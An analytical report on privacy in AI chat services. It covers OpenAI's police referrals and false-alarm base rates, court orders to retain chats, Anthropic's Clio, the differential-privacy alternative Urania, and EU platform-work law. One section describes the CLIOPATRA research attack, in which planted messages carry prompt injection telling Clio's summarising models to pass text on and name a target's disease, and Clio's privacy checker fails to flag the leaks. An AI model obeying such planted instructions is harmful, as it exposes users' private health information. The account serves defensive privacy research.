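Other referrals have had less certain results. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and forbade him to approach his son. He denies guilt. He may be dangerous, or the authorities may have detained a harmless man because of what he typed to a chatbot.

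His lawyer objects that OpenAI supplied only the man's side of the conversation. The Florida file also lacked ChatGPT's replies. Omitting the replies reduces the data that OpenAI shares, but it can remove context that OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to consider. If ChatGPT had replied "Here is a second draft of your chapter", an officer would read the user's previous message differently.

Anthropic has also reported a user to the police, alerting San Francisco officers in August 2026 to a man who had apparently threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to own a rifle. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one that will lead to harm. His examples were a novelist working out a murder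 plot and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens.

A police visit can do harm. Al-Sibai reports that many critics of the August disclosure feared what armed officers would do to someone in a mental health crisis. She adds that earlier in 2025 police had killed a man whose crisis involved an AI chatbot. She also raises the risk of "swatting", in which someone poses as another person and makes threats so that police will raid that person's home. A reviewer who sees only the messages may be unable to detect the impersonation.

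People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. Someone with violent thoughts who fears being reported may keep quiet, and then ChatGPT can't urge them to seek help and OpenAI gets no warning. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, also worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. No one knows how many people have changed what they type, so this harm is easy to overlook beside a case like Tumbler Ridge.

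Canadian privacy experts questioned the idea of a legal duty to report. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their email, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. He thought OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable" and that its main fault was how little the public knew about it. The sociologist Mike Zajko warned that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what they would receive under such a duty. Sharon Polsky, head of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

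Some alternatives involve fewer outsiders. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if the software and reviewers detect acute distress, but they don't get the conversation. In April OpenAI was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. These measures suit people who may harm themselves but are less suitable for threats to others, because a relative may be the intended victim.

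### Rare threats and false alarms

Very few ChatGPT users are planning to hurt anyone, so most of the people that even accurate software flags will be harmless. The following numbers are illustrative, except the figure of 900 million weekly users.

Suppose 90 users in a given week, or one in ten million, reveal a real plan for serious violence. The software flags nine in ten of them and mistakenly flags one in 10,000 other users. Reviewers then recognise nine in ten of the real plans they see and mistakenly refer one in 1,000 of the harmless users who were flagged. The last column shows what happens if OpenAI lowers the software's threshold to catch a few more real plans, and this doubles the number of false flags.

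| Each week | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real plans flagged | 81 | 86 |
| Harmless users flagged | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| Correct referrals | 73 | 77 |
| Mistaken referrals | 90 | 180 |

At the original threshold, about one flagged user in 1,100 is dangerous, and more than half of the referrals are mistakes. If each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to read, OpenAI would need about 375 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the actual team as "tiny" and unable to keep up. Tired reviewers would probably make more mistakes than the example assumes.

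Lowering the threshold produces four more correct referrals a week and 90 more mistaken ones. Some people would accept that, because a killing is far worse than an unnecessary police visit. But the lower threshold also means reviewers read the private conversations of another 90,000 harmless people every week.

The base-rate problem is a much stronger argument against lower detection thresholds, which O'Leary's letter left open as a possibility, than against the families' position. Human reviewers had already read the Tumbler Ridge account and banned the user for furthering violent activities, so it was not one of the 90,000 flags waiting for a reviewer. Real threats must be far more common among such accounts than among ChatGPT users in general. OpenAI could report more of these accounts without searching anyone else's conversations, and it does so under its more flexible criteria.

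### What the published figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. That is roughly a tenth of the number in the example, so OpenAI may be stricter than the imaginary reviewers, or real plans may be rarer. OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that the company did not name the countries involved or give the number of arrests or any earlier figure for comparison. It is also impossible to tell from the total how many referrals were mistaken.

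OpenAI publishes somewhat more about requests from governments. The 2025 figures are from its half-yearly report, and the 2026 figures are from its *Trust & transparency* page. Both sets exclude US national security requests.

| Requests received | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names and payments | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
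| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

In the 2025 period, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests, which the police make without a warrant. Yet in three months of 2026 it volunteered more reports than it had received content requests in the previous six months. Referrals may now be the more common way for the police to learn what someone told ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not say how much of a conversation it usually sends.

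OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics. The most useful would be how many referrals led to charges, how many led to help for the person concerned, and how many led to nothing. To report this, OpenAI would need the police to tell it what they found.

### The lawsuits and Bill C-34

Families affected by the shooting have sued OpenAI in California, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). British Columbia filed a civil suit against the company and Altman in September 2026, accusing them of failing to prevent the attack although they knew about the conversations. OpenAI's leaders have apologised publicly for not notifying the authorities, but no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the company had a legal duty to do so.

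The suits could change the company's incentives even if they fail. If OpenAI can face large claims for not making a report, and few for making one that turns out to be wrong, its lawyers will prefer that it report.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media and chatbot services. If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide, harm themselves or seriously hurt someone else, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Operators would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence or poses as a person. The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3 per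 cent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and courts could impose higher fines for the most serious offences.

The bill would not require companies to report users to the police, a duty Geist had argued against. It would instead require them to publish "the criteria and processes, if any" that they use to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury (quoted in Geist, 2026). This would have helped before Tumbler Ridge, when the public knew only the short description in the August post. A company could still choose a very high threshold, or none, as long as it said so.

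Critics think the bill will increase reporting anyway. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article, argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties give companies strong reasons to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police, which cautious companies might treat as a rule. The duty to interrupt a conversation is less worrying for privacy, because software can interrupt it without anyone at the company reading it. The bill also excludes private messaging, so it would treat a threat typed to a chatbot differently from the same threat sent to a friend. Geist's comparison with email calls that distinction into question.

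British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September the province asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). By 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to howardalaw's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). DLA Piper expects that many of the bill's provisions would take years to come into force.

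Canada's privacy commissioners were meanwhile pressing OpenAI to collect less personal information. paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) reports that in May the commissioners found OpenAI had gathered too much of it to train its models. OpenAI agreed to tell users within three months that it may review their chats and train models on them, and to advise them not to share sensitive information. Philippe Dufresne, the federal commissioner, said the duty to disclose risks to the authorities was a separate question that Parliament might take up.

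### The New York Times orders

A copyright case gave stored conversations another use. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained AI models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted the chatbot's answers as evidence, and feared people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted.

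OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. The order suspended that limit for people with free and paid personal accounts, but not for customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved.

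In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified the users. The publishers had originally wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had suggested 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The judges accepted that conversations containing no copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair.

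The first order extended the retention period, and the second added a use and new recipients. Neither was scope creep in Koops's sense, because the judges decided in public after hearing objections. But the users were not parties to the case, and Wang refused a user's request to intervene. The publishers' lawyers had to keep the sample confidential. Removing names from it gives only partial protection, as with Meta's screenshots, because people paste CVs and medical letters into ChatGPT. OpenAI could have analysed the conversations itself and given the publishers only totals, but the publishers had little reason to accept their opponent's count.

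## Clio and the study of AI conversations in aggregate

OpenAI's reviewers read individual conversations to find people who may be dangerous. A company that only wants to know what people use its AI for does not need to read anyone's messages. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system built on this idea. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents the system as a way to study the use of Claude "without the need for human reviewers to read raw conversations". Clio limits what analysts see but not what Anthropic collects, since a model can only summarise conversations that the company has kept.

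### From a conversation to a line on a chart

An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. Clio then drops every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model reads a sample of the answers and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Another model removes any group whose description still contains private details. Anthropic estimated that this process costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

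In this hypothetical example, the minimum group size is 50. A baker asks Claude for help with a letter:

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Conversation | "I'm Ines, I run the bakery on Lindal harbour. My wrist is ruined and Norvik Insurance won't pay. Write my appeal." |
| Model's answer | The user wants help appealing against a refused insurance claim for a work injury |
| Group | 340 similar answers, from 310 accounts |
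| What the analyst sees | "Write appeals against refused insurance claims", 340 conversations, 12 per cent of them in Spanish |

If four other people ask about restoring a chapel organ, their conversations form too small a group for the analyst to see. The analyst also can't learn that 300 of the refusals came from Norvik, although the public might well want to know. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy measures may hide some important groups, including discussions of public figures and organisations.

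### What the tests measured

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy was lower, at 84 per cent, on a second set about harmful topics, partly because some of those categories overlapped. To check Clio's summaries, reviewers had to read 200 real conversations, although Clio is meant to make such reading unnecessary. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate.

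In a privacy test, a model graded text from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 or 2 meant that the text could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations got a 1 or 2, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries of individual conversations and none of the descriptions of groups of conversations.

The last result is encouraging, but it covers few descriptions. If groups average 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumed in its cost estimate, 5,000 conversations produce about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. A model did the grading, though it had judged 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples correctly. The test also measured only accidental leaks, not deliberate attempts to cause them.

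### An attack with planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack meant to extract a user's private information from Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about the target, for instance that she is 47 and has a stiff neck, and wants to learn her diagnosis. The attacker opens Claude accounts and sends 49 near-identical messages about a woman of that age with that symptom. If the minimum group size is 50, Clio will drop these messages unless one more conversation joins them, and the target's is the most likely to. The messages also contain instructions to Clio's models (prompt injection) to pass the text on unchanged and to name the disease in the group's description. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for one that mentions a 47-year-old woman.

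The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with chats from 100 invented patients and 1,000 public conversations. When the copy used Claude models, an attacker who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom named the right disease in 39 per cent of cases. An AI model guessing from the same facts without Clio's output was right in 22 per cent. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a matching description named a disease, succeeded in 17 per cent of cases and was never wrong. The copy leaked more when it used other companies' models.

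Across four families of models, Clio's privacy checker flagged none of the 163 groups from which the attack extracted the disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score on the grounds that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone, although they can if the reader already knows whom to look for.

The attack is much less effective on large samples. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded against 2 per cent of targets when the copy used Claude models. The researchers reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

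Anthropic gave a fuller answer in August 2026, when it published results from Clio that it had shared with outside researchers. Clio had by then been renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls planting messages possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant messages or what question the study asked. Enough of the messages would also have to be selected in random sampling, and their description would have to pass both software and human review.

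Suppose users hold 100 million conversations during the study period and Clio samples 250,000 of them, or one in 400. An attacker who wants 49 planted messages in the sample must send about 19,600, and the target's conversation still has only a one in 400 chance of being included. If the attack works 2 per cent of the time when that conversation is included, its overall chance of success is about one in 20,000.

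Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not test their attack, because it left out people who know a study's design in advance, such as outside researchers and their acquaintances. They also note that malicious actors already send Claude messages in bulk. A disguised version of the attack also weakens human review as a defence, because it produces descriptions that look like requests for a paper on covid-19 and some disease.

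Anthropic is probably right that a stranger has little chance of exposing a chosen person this way. But the reply about insiders is good, and it will matter more if Anthropic gives more researchers access. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which would force an attacker to plant more messages but would not change how the attack works.

### Differential privacy and Urania

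The alternative is a mathematical guarantee that holds however badly the models behave. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one record should barely change what an analysis is likely to publish. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, state the standard definition:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, which includes some randomness, and x and x′ are sets of conversations that differ by one conversation. E is any result the analysis might produce, such as a description that mentions a kidney infection. ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of that result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions.

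Suppose a report has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning a kidney infection if your conversation is left out. If ε is 0.04 and δ is zero, including your conversation can raise that chance to at most 10.4 per cent, so a reader who sees the mention learns almost nothing about you. If ε is 5, the formula allows a chance above 99 per cent. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large one.

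Urania, developed at Google, applies this to Clio's task. It adds random noise when it forms the groups and again when it counts their members, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the top keywords to the model that writes the description. That model receives no conversations, so an instruction planted in one can't reach it. With the strictest settings in the paper, the noise typically changes a keyword's count by about five. This hardly affects a word that appears 800 times but can obscure one that appears eight times.

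Rare topics are therefore the worst affected. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on public conversations and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found.

| Setting | Total ε | Share of topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Weakest privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Strongest privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Even the strongest setting gave only a loose privacy guarantee, with an ε of 5, including the portion used to make the keyword list.

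An AI judge nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues doubt that people would agree. In one of their examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The Clio copy filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A simple test of leakage found little difference between the two systems. A detector that tried to tell whether one sensitive conversation was in the data scored 0.58 against the Clio copy and 0.53 against Urania, where random guessing would score 0.5.

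The planted-message attack shows a clearer difference between Urania and Clio. Annamalai and colleagues tried it on a version of Urania with a very weak privacy guarantee, an ε of 25, and with the names of the diseases on its keyword list. With Claude models, the cautious attacker was right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against Clio. The attacker could no longer tell a real diagnosis from a random keyword. Kairouz co-wrote both papers, so the comparison is not independent, but the result follows from how Urania works.

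Google has since used the method on real users' conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. They still found about 800 groups, with titles as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing". The noise matters much less with so many conversations. They did not measure which topics the noise had hidden, so the study shows that a strict guarantee can leave useful results but not how much it removes. Other differentially private methods now exist, and *SHIP* (2026) tests five such methods, including Urania.

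The privacy guarantee in both Google papers applies to each conversation rather than each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, an ε of 0.04 becomes 4, which permits a 55-fold change in the probability of a given output. Protection is therefore weakest for heavy users, who have revealed the most.

### When Clio leads back to accounts

Anthropic also runs Clio without most of its privacy limits to find people who misuse Claude. For this purpose, it turns off the minimum group size and the privacy checker, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues describe this in the same paper that introduced Clio. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic also tells users that it uses a "different version" for safety. Anthropic made this decision openly from the start, so it was not scope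 creep in Koops's sense, though someone who knew only the headline claim could easily think that Clio's results can never be traced to a person.

The safety version of Clio can find abuse that no single conversation reveals. In one case, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but staff investigated, found a coordinated spam operation and removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer. The company says it does not ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone, and that authorised staff read the conversations first.

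Clio can also protect users from Anthropic's other monitoring. Anthropic used it to find that its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, ordinary programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic could then correct the classifiers so that harmless users would not be reviewed.

These safety runs rely on access control to protect users, which failed at Meta. No such failure at Anthropic is publicly known. The design that makes Clio's research results hard to misuse doesn't protect users in the safety runs, because Anthropic has to remove it for those runs to work.

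### New questions and new readers

The research version has also gained more uses. Liu and colleagues note that Anthropic applied Clio to more than four million conversations to see which economic tasks people do with Claude. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic staff as saying that they use Clio's topics to find where Claude refuses too much, then commission new training data on those topics. They do not train on the conversations themselves, so users keep most of their privacy, but a tool for understanding AI use now also helps improve the product, a possibility the 2024 paper had mentioned.

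In 2026, outside researchers began to receive results from Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could not veto unwelcome findings, and it published the aggregate data. Such outside research is a strong argument for Clio, because without something like it, outsiders must rely on the company's own account of how people use Claude or on public datasets that may not be typical.

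The Oxford group studied how people feel while they use Claude. Feelings are among the most invasive targets in Ravid's classification of workplace monitoring, and Clio's published accuracy figures do not cover them. Anthropic warns in an appendix that the 2024 tests covered only conversation topics. It also warns that a model required to find a problem in every conversation will find one, and that descriptions tend to "assume the worst", so that ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". Researchers can't easily catch such errors because nobody is allowed to read the conversations.

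When a research run turns up misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. These results name no accounts, but the team could identify the accounts by running the safety version of Clio on the same topic. Research on how people use Claude can therefore lead to investigations of individual users.

A newer use concerns individuals more directly. Anthropic interviews users about AI and tells participants that it may combine their answers with "aggregated, privacy-preserving summaries" of their own Claude use. Participation is voluntary, and the purpose is still research. But Anthropic had promised that its research use of Clio would focus on broad patterns and never analyse "any specific individual or customer's behavior". Matching one person's answers with that person's chats comes close to such analysis, even if Anthropic publishes only group results.

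### How long Anthropic keeps the conversations

Clio hides conversations from analysts but doesn't delete them, so users' privacy also depends on Anthropic's retention rules. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that when a consumer deletes a chat, the company removes it from its storage systems within 30 days. It sets no deadline for chats that users leave in their history. Anthropic keeps other data for longer, and some of those periods have changed from the July 2024 rules in its *How long do you store personal data?*.

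| Consumer data | Retention period in 2026 | Change since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that the user lets Anthropic train on | Up to 5 years, without identifying details | New in August 2025 |
| Chats flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years | None |
| Safety scores for flagged chats | Up to 7 years | None |
| Feedback, with the chat it refers to | 5 years | Down from 10 years |

Anthropic now keeps feedback data for half as long as it used to, which is the opposite of scope creep. But it can keep a safety score marking a flagged chat as a violation for up to five years after deleting the chat. If a classifier mistook a Dungeons & Dragons character for a real threat, nobody can reread the deleted chat to correct the mistake.

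The largest change for consumers came on 28 August 2025, when Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users could choose whether the company trained its models on their chats, with a five-year retention period for those who agreed. Anthropic asked users to decide, so they had a chance to object. However, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may use flagged conversations to train models for its Safeguards team even if the user refused.

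Consent to training has also been used to select data for outside research. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. This was more cautious than sampling everyone, but it is not obvious that their consent covered a study of how much time programmers save.

Anthropic also edited its announcement of Clio. In June 2025 it still stated there that its models "are not trained on user conversations by default". By August 2026 it had removed that clause. The edit made the page consistent with the new policy, but someone who reads only the current version can't tell that the policy was once different.

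Business customers had stronger limits on data retention but lost one of them for a time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company normally deletes data sent through its programming interface within 30 days, and some customers had agreements under which it kept nothing. From 9 June 2026, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* overrode those agreements for Anthropic's most capable models, and the company kept every prompt and answer from those models for 30 days, on every platform, for safety purposes.

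Anthropic retained the data because it had seen attempts at fraud and sophisticated cyberattacks, some by people using credentials stolen from business customers, and it said such misuse was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. But less than three months later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a design that stores the monitoring data in cloud systems the customer controls. Anthropic had worked on it with more than 100 customers, and let eligible customers return to zero retention on two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, until the design was ready. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

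These customers could bargain, and they got a narrower system that was still meant to detect misuse. The June rule did not apply to people on consumer plans, because Anthropic was already keeping their conversations for safety purposes. The new storage option is not available to them.

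## Laws that limit what AI management systems may collect

Unlike Anthropic's business customers, couriers who find work through a delivery app can rarely bargain over what data the company stores, although the app assigns their jobs, sets their pay and tracks their routes. The EU's Platform Work Directive therefore lists data that such software may not handle. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but most missed the deadline. The list also does not protect people who work for ordinary employers.

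### What Article 7 forbids

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) restricts automated systems that monitor people or help to make decisions about them. It applies to both employees and the self-employed, from the start of recruitment. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

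| Data | What Article 7 forbids | What a platform may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or psychological state | Any processing | Record that a delivery was late, but not that the courier sounded angry |
| Private conversations, including those with colleagues and union representatives | Any processing | Probably keep messages that couriers send to its help desk |
| Data from times when someone is neither working nor offering to work | Collection | Record where a courier waits for orders with the app switched on |
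| Signs that someone will use a fundamental right, such as bargaining collectively | Processing data to predict this | Use the same data to plan routes |
| Traits such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion, health, union membership and sexual orientation | Processing data to infer them | Check a work permit where the law requires it |
| Biometric data, such as a face scan | Identifying someone by searching a database of stored scans | Compare a selfie with the same courier's earlier photo |

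The last example matters to platforms because some people rent out their accounts. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, confirm that a platform may still check whether the person holding the phone owns the account.

The Directive's recitals say that platforms can't rely on workers' consent, because people who depend on an app for income can't freely refuse. A note on the legal site Mondaq describes this as an express ban, but the articles contain no such rule, and recitals only guide how courts interpret a law. The lack of a rule makes little difference to the data in the table, since Article 7 has no exception for consent, but a platform could still try to rely on consent for other data.

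### Banning collection and restricting use

EU data protection law counts collecting, storing and using data as processing, so the bans on processing emotional data and private conversations apply from the moment a platform collects them. By contrast, the rules on predictions and inferences restrict use, so a platform can lawfully hold the data and breaks the law only when it analyses them for a forbidden purpose.

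Suppose several couriers finish their shifts near a union office every Thursday. The platform collected their routes to assign deliveries, but it may not use those routes to predict who will join a strike. If the app records a courier's walk to the union meeting after the courier has switched it off, the platform has broken the law, even if nobody looks at the data.

The Directive's off-duty rule sensibly bans collecting data rather than all processing. A ban on all processing while a courier was off duty would have prevented a platform from calculating her pay overnight or answering a customer's complaint after she had gone home.

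A ban on collection is also easier to enforce than a ban on prediction. An inspector can install the app, switch it off and see what the phone sends. To detect a forbidden prediction, the inspector would need access to the platform's software and to records of what its analysts did with it. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million after finding, among other things, that the app had sent couriers' locations to other companies while it ran in the background and, until August 2023, even when it was not active. The Directive was not yet in force, so the authority used the GDPR and Italian labour law. The case shows that a regulator can prove this kind of collection and that Europe had some protection against it before Article 7.

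However, a ban on collection rules out good uses as well as bad ones. Platforms need data on routes and working hours, so the Directive restricts how they may use it. They have much less need to know a courier's mood or where she spends her day off. Legislators could therefore ban the collection of such data outright, as Congress did with stopwatch times in 1915.

Article 7 would probably not cover a platform manager who took notes on couriers' private lives, as H&M's team leaders did with their staff, unless an automated system then used the notes. The article also does not limit how hard a platform may push people using data it lawfully holds. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Article 12 of the Directive partly addresses this by forbidding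 platforms to use such systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers, but it protects only people with employee status.

### A second notice when the system changes

Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers in writing what kinds of data it monitors, why and how it does so, and who receives the data. It must do this by a worker's first working day and again before any change that affects working conditions or the monitoring of performance. Such notice would have helped the bank clerks whose managers began timing them with a computer log. Workers' representatives must get a more detailed version before the system comes into use.

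The Directive's notice gives couriers a dated description to compare with later ones, which makes it harder for data collection to grow unnoticed. The description need not include how long the platform keeps the data. The GDPR requires companies to disclose that separately, but a longer retention period might not require a new notice under the Directive.

Platforms must also consult workers and their representatives when they assess privacy risks. They must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and only a human may close someone's account. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum.

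### Four countries met the deadline

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the Directive by 2 December, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three countries, not including Lithuania.

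Germany was among the member states running late. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents the German state governments, had recently urged the federal government to present a draft bill before the deadline. On deadline day, the European Commission asked member states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

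The delay matters because a directive requires governments to pass their own laws. A courier in a country that has not done so generally can't sue a private platform under Article 7 itself, though courts there should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The Commission can take a late government to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for a fine, but that doesn't help the courier in the meantime. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protection, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Under the Directive, implementing it is not a valid reason to weaken protection.

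### Plans to protect other employees

Ordinary employers have adopted similar software. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized companies in the EU, in which 42 per cent used AI or algorithmic management. Thirty-six per cent named performance monitoring among their current uses.

In December 2025, the European Parliament voted 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, for rules that would cover workplaces generally. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (European Parliament, 2025) says the new law should prohibit employers from collecting, storing, selling or otherwise processing data on workers' emotions, brain states or private communications, or data about them while they are off duty. On off-duty data, this goes further than Article 7, which forbids only collection.

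Reporters disagreed about what Parliament had asked for. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, writes that members removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party, leaving it unclear whether the rules should be binding. Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management* describes the same vote as a request for legislation. Parliament's summary supports the second reading, since it refers to a proposal that the Commission should present. Agence Europe later quoted the Commission as committing itself to respond with "a legislative act", depending on consultation with employers and unions.

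That act is likely to be the Quality Jobs Act. In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission lists protection from "excessive monitoring" among the act's aims and promises a proposal by the end of the year. It had still not published one on 1 December, when the building workers' union federation EFBWW joined a rally outside its headquarters. Even if the proposal appears in December and includes a list like Article 7's, Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it, and governments would then need time to implement it.

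### The AI Act's ban on reading emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission's guidelines interpret the EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. An employer therefore may not use a webcam to judge whether call-centre staff are bored, but the ban does not cover software that detects frustration in the wording of their emails. The Platform Work Directive forbids a platform to process data on a courier's emotional state, whether the data come from her voice or her messages, and it has no safety exception.

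The AI Act also does not count fatigue or pain as emotions, and it mentions systems that detect tiredness in drivers. A camera that warns a truck driver when his eyes are closing is therefore allowed without the safety exception, while one that scores how irritable he looks would need it. Under the guidelines, the exception is narrow and covers protecting life and health, but not theft prevention or general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout.

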